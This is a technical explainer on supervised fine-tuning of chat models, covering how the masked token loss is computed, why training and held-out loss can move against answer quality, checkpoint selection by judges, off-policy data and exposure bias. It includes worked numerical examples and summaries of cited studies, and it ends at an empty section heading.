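# How supervised fine-tuning on chat data can lower training loss while teaching bad habits

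## What supervised fine-tuning on chat data trains, and what its loss measures

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stage in making a chatbot, developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on example conversations, so that it learns to give similar answers. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters to make the tokens of the example answers more probable. Developers usually track progress with one number, the training loss, which falls as the model predicts those tokens better.

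A falling training loss is good evidence that the model is getting better at predicting the responses in its training data. But the loss doesn't measure how the model handles prompts that users write, or the answers it composes itself. A model can finish supervised fine-tuning with a low loss and unwanted habits. It may write too much, sound more confident than its accuracy justifies, or change its behaviour because of prompt details that are irrelevant to the task.

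Some training of this kind is necessary because a pretrained model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, gives the example of a model that is given a quiz question and may well produce another one, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. Similarly, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that a pretrained model told to summarise an article in three sentences would probably continue the article instead.

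### One example, from conversation to loss

A training example might contain a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to be a helpful assistant, a user's question asking for the capital of Australia, and the answer "It is Canberra." A program writes these messages into one string using a fixed format called the chat template, which puts a marker before each message to show whose it is and another where the message ends. Templates differ between developers and can add their own text. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) documents one that includes a default system prompt about function calling, so a conversation without a system prompt still goes into training with one.

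The program then splits the string into tokens. Five of them belong to the answer: "It", "is", "Canberra", the full stop, and the marker that ends the turn. The model learns when to stop by learning to predict that marker.

Usually only these five count towards the loss, and the trainer masks the rest. Every prediction still depends on the prompt, but the model is not trained to predict what the user would ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons: the model is meant to produce the assistant's response, and loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

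Masking is a convention, and some researchers have argued against it. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes instruction tokens in the loss and leaves out only the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for prompt and answer tokens. Masking is the special case where these weights are 0 and 1, respectively. One of the paper's arguments is that full weight on the answers may lead a model to overfit response patterns that are common in the data.

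For each answer token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text before it. During training, that text always comes from the example. If the model would have begun its answer with "Sydney" but the example begins with "It", the model still predicts the next token from "It". This procedure is called teacher forcing. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

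Write the tokens of the whole string as x₁ to x_T, and let m_t be 1 for an answer token and 0 for any other. The training loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \,\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

where p_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the correct token. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early comparison of open instruction datasets, has the same formula without the division, which only turns the sum into an average per token. With invented probabilities, the Canberra example works out as follows.

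| Answer token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| full stop | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| end-of-turn marker | 0.7 | 0.357 |

The negative logs add up to 1.889, and dividing by the five tokens gives a loss of 0.378. Suppose further training raises the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the other four unchanged. The loss drops to 0.260, almost a third lower, because the model has learned that answers in this dataset tend to open with "It". The model is no surer than before that the capital is Canberra. The formula gives the same weight to tokens that carry the fact as to tokens that carry only style, and it gives no credit for a correct answer in other words, such as "Canberra" on its own.

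In longer conversations, the trainer also scores each of the assistant's turns given everything said before it. Xiao and Zhu explain that a single run of the model over the whole conversation can compute all of these scores.

Because the loss is averaged over tokens, long answers dominate it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) publishes the composition of the SFT data that a team at Amazon used to turn GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model, into an assistant. Of 44.5 billion tokens, 27.0 billion count towards the loss after masking. Mathematics and multi-step coding sessions make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens that count. General chat makes up 12.2% of those tokens, so chat answers could get noticeably worse without changing the overall loss much.

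### Perplexity, epochs and the held-out split

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and so carries no extra information. In the Canberra example the perplexity is 1.46, meaning that the model's uncertainty is, on average, about that of an even choice among 1.46 tokens.

The Rufus-Air team trained for three epochs, or three passes through all the training examples. The loss began at 0.84, a perplexity of about 2.3, and fell to 0.42 by the end of the first epoch. It then dropped in a step each time the data started over, first to 0.38 and then to 0.34. Chang and colleagues interpret these steps as a sign that the model was being trained on the same data again. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and instruction following had flattened within the first epoch, and the team carried forward a checkpoint from step 3,799 of 7,112.

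A more direct way to check for memorisation is to keep some examples out of training and compute the same average loss on them. If this held-out loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is fitting its training examples at the expense of similar ones. The held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the training examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* holds out 1,300 of 259,922 examples from one preference dataset and 1,135 of 61,135 from another. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tracked changes inside a model using 2,000 training and 100 test examples from the same source for each of three tasks.

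A held-out split of this kind has the same prompt phrasing, template and answer style as the training data. If most example answers close with an offer of further help, predicting that offer lowers both the training loss and the held-out loss. The held-out loss is a fair test for memorised examples, but it is almost no use for detecting a habit that runs through the whole dataset.

### What comes before and after SFT

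In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, with no masking. SFT comes next. Developers often follow it with preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred, and reinforcement learning, in which a program or a judge scores the model's own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air has seven stages after SFT, all of which build on the model SFT produced.

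Researchers disagree about how much SFT itself contributes. Xiao and Zhu discuss the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly makes it more likely to use them in its answers. They cite a 65-billion-parameter model that became competitive after training on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and a finding that models can learn to follow instructions from training on answers alone, without the instructions. Chang and colleagues describe SFT as "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". Before any reinforcement learning, their model scored 90.8 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 84.2 for the original developer's finished version. These positions may conflict less than they seem to, because the hypothesis is most plausible for training on a thousand chat answers, which is very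 different from training on nine million examples full of worked reasoning.

Two other measures are useful for comparing a model before and after a stage. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For next-token probabilities p and q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. If p splits evenly between two tokens and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence from p to q is 0.51, and from q to p it is 0.37. Researchers use it to measure how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Some also add it as a penalty in reinforcement learning to limit that movement, though the Olmo 3 team left the penalty out. Averaged over the training distribution, the SFT loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the model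 plus the unavoidable uncertainty in the example answers, which exists because one question has many acceptable wordings. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the model towards the dataset's whole distribution of answers, including their length, tone and errors.

To measure a win rate, two models write their own answers to the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, so 120 wins in 200 comparisons is 60%. The judge may be a person or, much more cheaply, another language model. The result depends on the judge, the opponent and the prompts, and some evaluations correct for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts, Chang and colleagues report a win rate of 53.0 for their finished model and 60.3 for the original developer's version, although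 their model leads on every other benchmark they report. A judge can also grade answers singly. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, a language model scores open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1.

### Where the example answers come from

Hired writers produced much of the early data, following written guidelines to compose prompts and example answers. This process is slow and expensive. Xiao and Zhu warn that such data can carry the writers' biases. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that in one well-known case the writers were not representative of users and almost all the text was in English.

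Logs of real conversations come closer to what people ask. ShareGPT, one source in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, contains conversations that chatbot users chose to share. WildChat is a larger log, and it supplies 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million SFT examples for Olmo 3, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). But real requests are unevenly distributed. While preparing chat prompts for reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team found so much role-play that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in 57,819 samples, and they limited every character to at most ten appearances. Logs also include the answers of whichever chatbot the users were talking to.

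The third source is a stronger model, which either answers prompts that developers have collected or writes both the prompts and the answers. In the self-instruct method, which Xiao and Zhu describe, a model sees a few sample tasks and writes a new one with its answer. New tasks that pass a filter join the pool, and the cycle repeats. Chang and colleagues drew all nine million of their examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets contain answers from DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-120B and other models. Most of this data is off-policy, meaning that a person or another model wrote the answers, and the model being trained learns their style as well as their content.

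### Verbosity, overconfidence and prompt habits

The habits that SFT can teach in this way fall into three groups, and each takes a different comparison to detect.

A response is verbose when it is longer than the user needs. For example, suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. "No, it is 7 times 13" would be enough, but the model defines prime numbers, tests each small divisor under its own heading, restates the result and offers to check other numbers. Everything in the answer is true, and the fault is only apparent when the answer is compared with a shorter one that is equally useful.

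A model is overconfident when it sounds more certain than its accuracy justifies. Suppose it is asked when a small town's public library opened and replies, "The library opened in 1923." The length is fine, but if only thirty of a hundred such replies are correct and all sound equally certain, the model is overconfident. Detecting this requires many questions with known answers, because no single reply reveals it.

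A prompt habit is a behaviour whose frequency depends on features of the prompt that should make no difference to the task. For example, a model might be trained on data in which every conversation opens with the same system prompt and most answers end with a question to the user. When a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol under that system prompt, the model answers "78 °C. Would you like to know about methanol as well?" Without the system prompt, it answers "78 °C" and stops. Either answer might seem acceptable on its own, so the habit is visible only when someone compares answers to the same question with and without the system prompt.

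## Why the loss and the quality of answers can move in opposite directions

Early in fine-tuning, the loss and the quality of the answers tend to improve together, because the model is still learning to answer questions at all. Later, the loss can keep falling while the answers get worse, because it averages over tokens, many of which have little to do with whether an answer is right. The held-out loss can also rise while the answers get better, because a few confident mistakes add a lot to the loss but may do little harm in use. Several teams have directly measured the held-out loss rising as answers improve. The evidence for answers getting worse as the loss falls is more indirect, although simple arithmetic shows how it can happen.

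### How the loss can fall while answers get worse

Take a 200-token example answer on which a model's average loss is 1.0. Suppose that 180 of the tokens carry only style, such as the opening phrase, the headings, the connecting words and the closing offer of help. The other 20 carry the content: names, dates, numbers, the step on which an argument turns. Let both groups start at 1.0. Further training then lowers the style tokens to 0.5 each and raises the content tokens to 2.0 each. The new average is

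$$\frac{180 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 2.0}{200} = 0.65$$

The training loss drops by 35%, which looks like a good run on a chart, even though the probability of each content token falls from about 0.37 to about 0.14. If a correct answer depends on three such tokens, a model sampling from its own probabilities gets all three right about 5% of the time before the change and about 0.25% after it.

Predictions of the content tokens could have become much worse while the average loss still fell. The total loss on the style tokens fell by 90, so the loss on each content token could have risen to 5.5, a probability of 0.4%, before the average returned to 1.0.

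The loss on content tokens can rise even though training also works to lower it, because all tokens share the same parameters. The style recurs in every example and pushes those parameters the same way each time, while a particular date may occur once in the whole dataset. The effect should weaken as the model gets good at the style, since well-predicted tokens produce small updates. After enough passes, the model may also memorise the content of its training examples, though this doesn't help with questions outside the data. The outcome in the example is therefore possible in fine-tuning, but the mathematics doesn't make it inevitable.

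Answers can also get worse without any rise in the loss on content. If the example answers are padded or wrong, and the model would have written better ones by itself, a lower loss means the model has moved closer to the worse answers.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested whether models whose training loss had levelled off could answer their own training examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer among plausible wrong ones, and ran the fine-tuned model on it five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model was wrong all five times. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned. A model guessing among four options would also be wrong all five times about 24% of the time, so one round of this test is weak evidence, but Xue and colleagues report that the unlearned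 examples were stable across random seeds.

They traced the failures to five causes:

- knowledge that the original model never had
- examples that contradict what it learned in pretraining
- examples that contradict each other
- later examples that overwrite earlier ones
- too little training on rare or complex patterns

Most of these concern content. The result shows that failures can persist after the loss has converged, and Xue and colleagues warn that improvements in aggregate scores can hide such failures. The result doesn't show that those answers got worse during training, and choosing an option is a different task from writing a chat answer.

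A much smaller experiment separates form from content more sharply. Gopinath and Sivanesan (2026), in *Vectorizing Classical Tamil*, trained small models from scratch on 1,262 pairs of classical verses and prose commentaries. One model gave the authentic word order of a verse a higher probability than a rearranged version in 107 of 112 comparisons. When the same model wrote commentaries for 30 held-out verses, its word-overlap score with the real commentaries was 0.060, while a fixed string of the 25 most common commentary words scored 0.108. Models this small, with no pretraining, are weak evidence about chatbots, but the results show that a model can learn to prefer the right form while learning almost nothing about the content.

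A related mismatch occurs in pretraining. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on web text of low, medium and high quality, with 96 passes over each set. Benchmark scores improved with the quality of the text, but the medium-quality run had the lowest held-out loss, so a team choosing its data by held-out loss would have missed the set with the best benchmark scores.

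These studies support the 200-token example only indirectly, because none of them tracked style and content tokens separately during the fine-tuning of a chat model.

### Why a held-out split from the same dataset misses the problem

In the 200-token example, the loss on a held-out split from the same dataset would also fall while the answers got worse, because the held-out answers share the style the model has learned. If the loss on their content tokens rose from 1.0 to 2.0 and the loss on their style tokens fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the held-out loss would fall to 0.65, just as the training loss did. To notice the damage, someone would have to read the model's answers or compute the loss on the content tokens alone, which requires deciding which tokens those are.

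The prompts in such a split are familiar too. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters for agents, models that act over many steps. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the model reads a description of a room and replies with one action at a time. The standard held-out tasks are new instances of the six types of chore in the training data, so they fine-tuned on only three types and tested on new instances of all six.

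After fine-tuning, Ministral 3-8B completed 98.6% of the held-out tasks of familiar types and 34.4% of those of unfamiliar types. Without fine-tuning, but with two relevant past attempts in its prompt, it completed 54.8% of the familiar types and 47.5% of the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar types are somewhat harder, but this explains only part of the fine-tuned model's gap.

After fine-tuning, the success rate of another model, Qwen 2.5-7B, rose from 35.6% to 86.3% on the familiar types but fell from 23.0% to 21.3% on the unfamiliar types, a difference of one task in 61. Ferraz and colleagues suspect that this model's original training data included ALFWorld tasks, which may have raised its starting scores. A typical held-out split, drawn from the familiar types, would have shown only the improvement. A loss computed on those same tasks would have the same limitation.

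### Held-out loss rising while answers improve

Developers of chat models saw the opposite pattern early, with answers improving as the held-out loss rose. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by hired labelers. The held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but training for longer improved both people's ratings of the answers and the scores from a reward model, a separate model that OpenAI had trained on human rankings to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI used the reward-model scores to choose its final SFT model.

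*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023), often cited for the superficial alignment hypothesis, reported the same problem with a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues trained the model for 15 epochs and found that perplexity "does not correlate with generation quality". In an appendix, they report that perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose as ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers rose. They picked a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. These prompts had no example answers, so they could not be used to compute a loss.

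Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, published results for every epoch of one such run. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a public pretrained model, for 15 epochs on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4-Turbo. After each epoch they computed the loss on 100 held-out examples and had the model answer their prompts. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. They ran the same kind of comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark of 805 prompts. The win rates below are corrected for answer length ("length-controlled").

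| Epoch | Held-out loss | Win rate on the 100 held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 1.97 | 45.6% | 29.9% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 13 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 29.4% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

The held-out loss was lowest at epoch 2, and that checkpoint won 16.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Kaur and colleagues instead chose epoch 11, which had the best win rate on the 100 held-out prompts. It won 29.77% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, even though its perplexity was far worse, at 8.9 against 3.3 for epoch 2. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the sampling error is below two percentage points and chance can't explain the difference in win rate.

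However, the loss and the quality of answers don't move in opposite directions throughout training. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came by epoch 5, when the loss had risen only to 1.30. From epoch 7 onwards, the loss rose by another 0.63 while the win rate moved between 28.1% and 30.8% with no clear trend, so the rising loss in those epochs didn't indicate better or worse answers.

This result comes from one run of one model, and the judge may have been biased, because the judge and the writer of the training examples were both versions of GPT-4-Turbo. Later epochs may have brought the model's style closer to its teacher's, and the judge may score that style higher. In a separate comparison, Kaur and colleagues trained the same base model on 1,000 examples from GPT-4-Turbo and, separately, on 1,000 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The win rates were 38.5% and 25.5%, respectively. The gap could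 come from the judge favoring its own family's style or from GPT-4-Turbo's examples being better. Kaur and colleagues read the examples and found Claude's slightly less illustrative.

In their agent experiments, Ferraz and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the simulation determines whether a task succeeded. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 50 epochs on the easier types of chore, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested a checkpoint every five epochs. On ALFWorld, the held-out loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then climbed steadily. The success rate often kept improving long after that, on both familiar task types and ones absent from the training data. The same thing happened in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where some of the best checkpoints came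 near the end of training.

Ferraz and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The curves were not smooth, and success dropped sharply at some late checkpoints. A rising held-out loss was a poor reason to stop training, but training for longer was not always safe. These agents write short commands, one per turn, so the result may not fully carry over to long chat answers.

### Why this is possible

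The loss on a single token has no upper limit. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.50, while giving the correct token a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, about as much as ten tokens at a probability of one half together. A task score, by contrast, drops by one point for a wrong answer, whether the model gave that answer a probability near 1 or one only slightly higher than the alternatives.

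Suppose that ten held-out questions each turn on one token. The figures here are invented.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the correct token ranks first | 6, at probability 0.6 | 8, at probability 0.99 |
| Questions where another token ranks first | 4, with the correct token at 0.3 | 2, with the correct token at 0.001 |
| Average loss | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Correct when the model takes its top-ranked token | 60% | 80% |
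| Correct on average when the model samples | 48% | 79% |

The loss rises by three quarters while the model gets two more questions right. Nearly all of the late checkpoint's loss comes from the two questions it gets badly wrong. The last row shows that the improvement doesn't depend on always taking the top-ranked token, which matters because chat models often sample tokens according to their probabilities.

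Another reason is that an open-ended question can be answered well in many wordings, and the held-out loss scores the model on only one of them. If ten openings are equally good and equally common in the held-out examples, a model that gives each a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on the opening. Further training could raise one opening to 0.91 and lower the others to 0.01 each. The loss would then rise to 4.15, even though every answer would still open just as well. The answers would be less varied, which users may or may not mind.

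Ni and colleagues studied this effect with multiple-choice questions. They pretrained an ordinary left-to-right language model with a billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they measured the loss on the correct option and the average loss on the wrong ones. The correct options already had the lower loss at the first checkpoint. As the model overfitted, both losses rose, meaning that it assigned a lower probability to correct and wrong options alike. But the loss on the wrong options rose faster, so the gap kept widening.

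The score on a benchmark of this kind depends only on the gap between the options' losses. To use invented numbers again, if the loss on the correct option rose from 3.0 to 4.0 and the loss on a wrong option rose from 3.5 to 5.5, the correct option would have become less likely in absolute terms. But it would have gone from 1.6 to 4.5 times as likely as the wrong one.

This clearly demonstrates the mechanism in pretraining, where the model saw the same web text dozens of times. Its extension to chat fine-tuning is an inference. For text that a model writes itself, Ni and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that misplaced confidence on inessential tokens does limited harm to the task as a whole. Their results with code-writing models were consistent with it, since benchmark scores declined much later than expected from the held-out loss. But they report that performance falls if the repetition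 goes on long enough.

The rise in held-out loss still matters. In the ten-question example, the late checkpoint gets two questions wrong, compared with four for the early one. But it gives its wrong answers probabilities close to 1, while the early checkpoint only slightly favoured its wrong answers. Anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust is worse off on those two questions.

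### What the loss is still good for

It seems largely true that developers watch the loss for purposes other than judging the quality of answers, and that it works well for those purposes, as long as it is clear what they are.

The loss is useful for detecting faults in the training set-up, because these usually affect most tokens at once. A model that assigns equal probability to 128,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.8. If a run starts near 11.8 when it should start near 1, the pretrained parameters probably did not load. A loss close to zero within the first few steps suggests that the answers are leaking into the input, or that the mask leaves only the template's markers to predict. The loss reveals such faults almost immediately and without extra computation, whereas finding them with a judge might take hours.

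The level of the held-out loss can also show that a model has barely learned. In Gopinath and Sivanesan's experiment, a second model, built to turn verses into commentaries, had a lowest held-out loss of 9.42. That is a perplexity of about 12,000, which means the model could barely predict the next word in a commentary it had not seen. The position of the minimum is a less reliable sign of under-training. In the run by Kaur and colleagues, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was still under-trained, judging by its answers.

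A widening gap between the training loss and the held-out loss is good evidence of memorisation. When Gopinath and Sivanesan trained their verse-to-commentary model with supervision, the training loss fell from 5.78 to 1.86 over 20 epochs. The held-out loss reached its minimum at epoch 4 and had risen to 9.79 by epoch 20, higher than after the first epoch. They concluded that the later progress was memorisation and went back to the checkpoint from epoch 4. The project's generated commentaries also suggest memorisation. Four of five that they inspected opened with the same phrase, although the verses were different, and they found long passages copied exactly from the training data.

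The same widening gap presumably appeared in the InstructGPT and LIMA runs, where the answers were improving. The results likely differed because those models had learned a great deal in pretraining, so they could grow overconfident about the wording of their example answers and still answer other questions usefully. The Tamil models had only their 1,136 training pairs to draw on. A rising held-out loss therefore shows that a model is fitting its examples too closely, but not whether this harms its answers. Fitting too closely matters a good deal if the examples contain private information, or if copying them would be a fault in itself.

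### Choosing a checkpoint by its answers

Instead of stopping at the lowest held-out loss, developers can save checkpoints throughout training, have each one answer the same prompts, and keep the one that gives the best answers. The studies above did this in three ways, which require different amounts of resources.

Reading the answers requires no extra tools but takes the most human time. Zhou and colleagues would have had to read 300 answers to check one answer to each of their 50 prompts at all six checkpoints from the fifth epoch to the tenth. That is manageable for one model but a lot of work for a team comparing dozens of runs.

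Once a reward model exists, it can score any number of answers with almost no further effort. But training one requires human rankings, and for InstructGPT the labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Building one makes sense for a developer who needs it for reinforcement learning anyway.

Kaur and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Judging 15 checkpoints on 100 prompts each takes 1,500 comparisons, just under twice the number needed to run AlpacaEval once on a finished model. Training a model of this size for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples took about 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors. For small fine-tuning runs, judging the checkpoints can therefore be a large part of the total cost, even though the amounts are modest. Evaluating agents costs more because every test is a whole episode. A checkpoint may need 50 actions for each ALFWorld task and up to 150 for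 the longest ScienceWorld tasks. For their main comparisons, Ferraz and colleagues avoided this expense by fixing the length of training in advance, at 10 epochs for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld.

Small prompt sets also make the choice of checkpoint noisy. With 100 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points. Epoch 11 scored 52.8% in the selection round, while the epochs on either side scored 39.5% and 42.8%. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, its lead over them shrank to one or two points. Some of the peak was probably luck, as one should expect when picking the highest of fifteen uncertain scores. This did little harm here, since the chosen checkpoint finished one point below the best. But the winning score from a selection round tends to overstate the model's quality, so a fair estimate needs fresh prompts. Halving the standard error takes four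 times as many prompts, which quadruples the cost.

The choice of prompts probably matters more than their number. Kaur and colleagues drew their 100 prompts from the same dataset as the training examples, so a habit tied to that dataset's phrasing would have appeared in every checkpoint's answers, and comparing prompts would not have revealed it. Testing on prompts from other sources as well, as Ferraz and colleagues did with their unfamiliar chores, takes more work, but the selection round can't detect such habits without it.

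## Where the training data differ from the model's use

Training loss and the usual held-out loss both measure how well a model predicts text from the fine-tuning dataset. In use, the model works with different text. Users' prompts may be unlike those in the dataset, and the dataset's example answers may be unlike anything the model would have written. The model also has to continue from its own words, which it never does in training.

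Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 support questions, each with one reply from an experienced agent. Every training conversation ends after that reply, so the data contain no follow-ups like "that didn't work, now the light is red." The agents also write in clipped sentences and in-house abbreviations that the model would hardly ever produce. And if the model begins its answer by naming the wrong product, it has to continue from a sentence that no agent wrote. These three problems can occur in a single conversation, but they have different fixes. The first calls for more varied prompts, the second for different example answers, and the third for training on text that the model has begun itself.

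### Prompts unlike the users' prompts

The prompts in a dataset can differ from users' prompts in their source, topics and number of turns. An exam question, or a prompt written by another model, usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a user may leave out much of that information. A dataset made up mostly of mathematics and code contains little about tenancy disputes. A model trained only on single questions with single answers is not trained to handle corrections or follow-up questions that depend on the first answer.

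The average loss can obscure a mismatch between the training data and the model's use. If multi-turn conversations supply 2% of the answer tokens, doubling the loss on them raises the average by about 2%, even when most of the product's conversations have several turns.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested how a model performs when one rule in the prompt changes between training and testing. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In a street-navigation task, the model had to give compass directions such as "northeast" in training and turns such as "slightly left" in testing.

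Further SFT lowered the scores under the changed rules in all four tests. In the text versions, success at the card game fell from 11.5% to 3.4%, and the share of correct navigation steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. In the image versions, the card game score fell from 11.2% to 5.6% and the navigation score from 35.7% to 2.5%. A score of 1.3% is worse than guessing at random among the four possible turns, so the model probably kept answering in compass directions, as every training answer had done, rather than losing its spatial ability. This is close to a prompt habit, except that the model ignored a relevant feature of the prompt.

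These are extreme conditions, since each model trained on one task under one rule. A model trained on chat data with thousands of differently worded instructions should be less fragile. But the experiment shows that a model can follow the pattern of its training answers even when a plain instruction tells it to do otherwise.

### Example answers unlike the model's own

Most SFT data are off-policy, so they contain tokens that the model would rarely choose. When the model assigns an example token probability p, the training step raises its internal score for that token with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Improbable tokens therefore change the model much more than tokens it would have written anyway. A dataset full of improbable tokens moves the parameters further, and the model's other abilities depend on those same parameters.

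Perplexity under the original model is the obvious way to measure how foreign a dataset is, but it has a flaw. A token can be improbable simply because many continuations are equally good. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, correct for this by adding the entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of a token that the model draws itself:

$$\varphi = \ln p(x) + H, \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

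If the model considers ten openings equally likely and the example uses one of them, ln p is −2.30, H is 2.30 and φ is zero. The token is exactly as surprising as the model's own choices would be. If the model instead gives 0.99 to one token and 0.001 to each of ten others, and the example uses one of those ten, the entropy is only about 0.08 and φ is about −6.8. Averaged over text that the model samples itself, φ is zero. Averaged over text from another source, φ is minus the KL divergence from that source to the model, provided that the source's choices have the same entropy as the model's.

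Zhang and colleagues compared datasets with models' own answers to the same questions and found that most tokens were similar. A few outliers accounted for the difference, which they attribute to connecting and transitional words, where writing styles diverge. So a dataset can differ from a model's own answers mainly in style, even when the content is consistent with them.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether this affects results, in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 pretrained ones with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, each built mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. The data came from ten English datasets covering general chat, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. Most runs used 1,000 examples, and some used 20,000. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks but report mainly on ten of the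 base models, because the test conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted the gains better than the similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark did. Answer length was only modestly related to performance. Topic also mattered, since mathematical data helped most on mathematics and code helped most on code. But two general chat datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, improved scores across most tasks. FLAN, a collection of older question-answering and reasoning tasks, lowered most scores, but not the one on Natural Questions, a benchmark whose questions also appear in FLAN.

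This doesn't contradict the finding that held-out perplexity is a poor guide to when to stop training. Harada and colleagues used the original model's perplexity, computed before training, to compare datasets. Zhou and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's held-out perplexity to compare checkpoints.

The result is still a correlation over ten datasets, which also differ in ways other than perplexity. For example, FLAN draws on tasks with very short answers, so its perplexity may partly reflect a format that also scores badly on chat benchmarks. Low perplexity also cannot be the only goal, because the model would learn nothing from text it already predicts perfectly.

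### Exposure bias

The third difference, which researchers call exposure bias, comes from teacher forcing and arises even when the prompts and the answers are ideal.

It helps to have a word for everything the model conditions on when it predicts a token. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls the prompt plus the answer so far a state. Write s for a state, and let ℓ(s, θ) be the model's expected loss on whatever a good writer would put next. There are then two averages to consider:

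$$L_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{data}}}\big[\ell(s,\theta)\big], \qquad L_{\text{own}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\theta}}\big[\ell(s,\theta)\big]$$

The left-hand average is taken over states from the dataset, and the right-hand average over states from answers the model writes itself. SFT minimises the left-hand average, but users experience something closer to the right-hand one. Nobody can compute the right-hand average from the dataset, because it has no record of what a good writer would add after the model's own wrong first sentence. The right-hand average also shifts during training, since each step changes the model and therefore the states it reaches.

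A model that matched the data perfectly would have no such gap, since its own text would have the same distribution as the examples. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) therefore argues that exposure bias is a failure of generalisation and not a fault built into the method. In practice some error always remains, so it matters how much that error grows once the model is writing by itself.

#### The compounding-error bound

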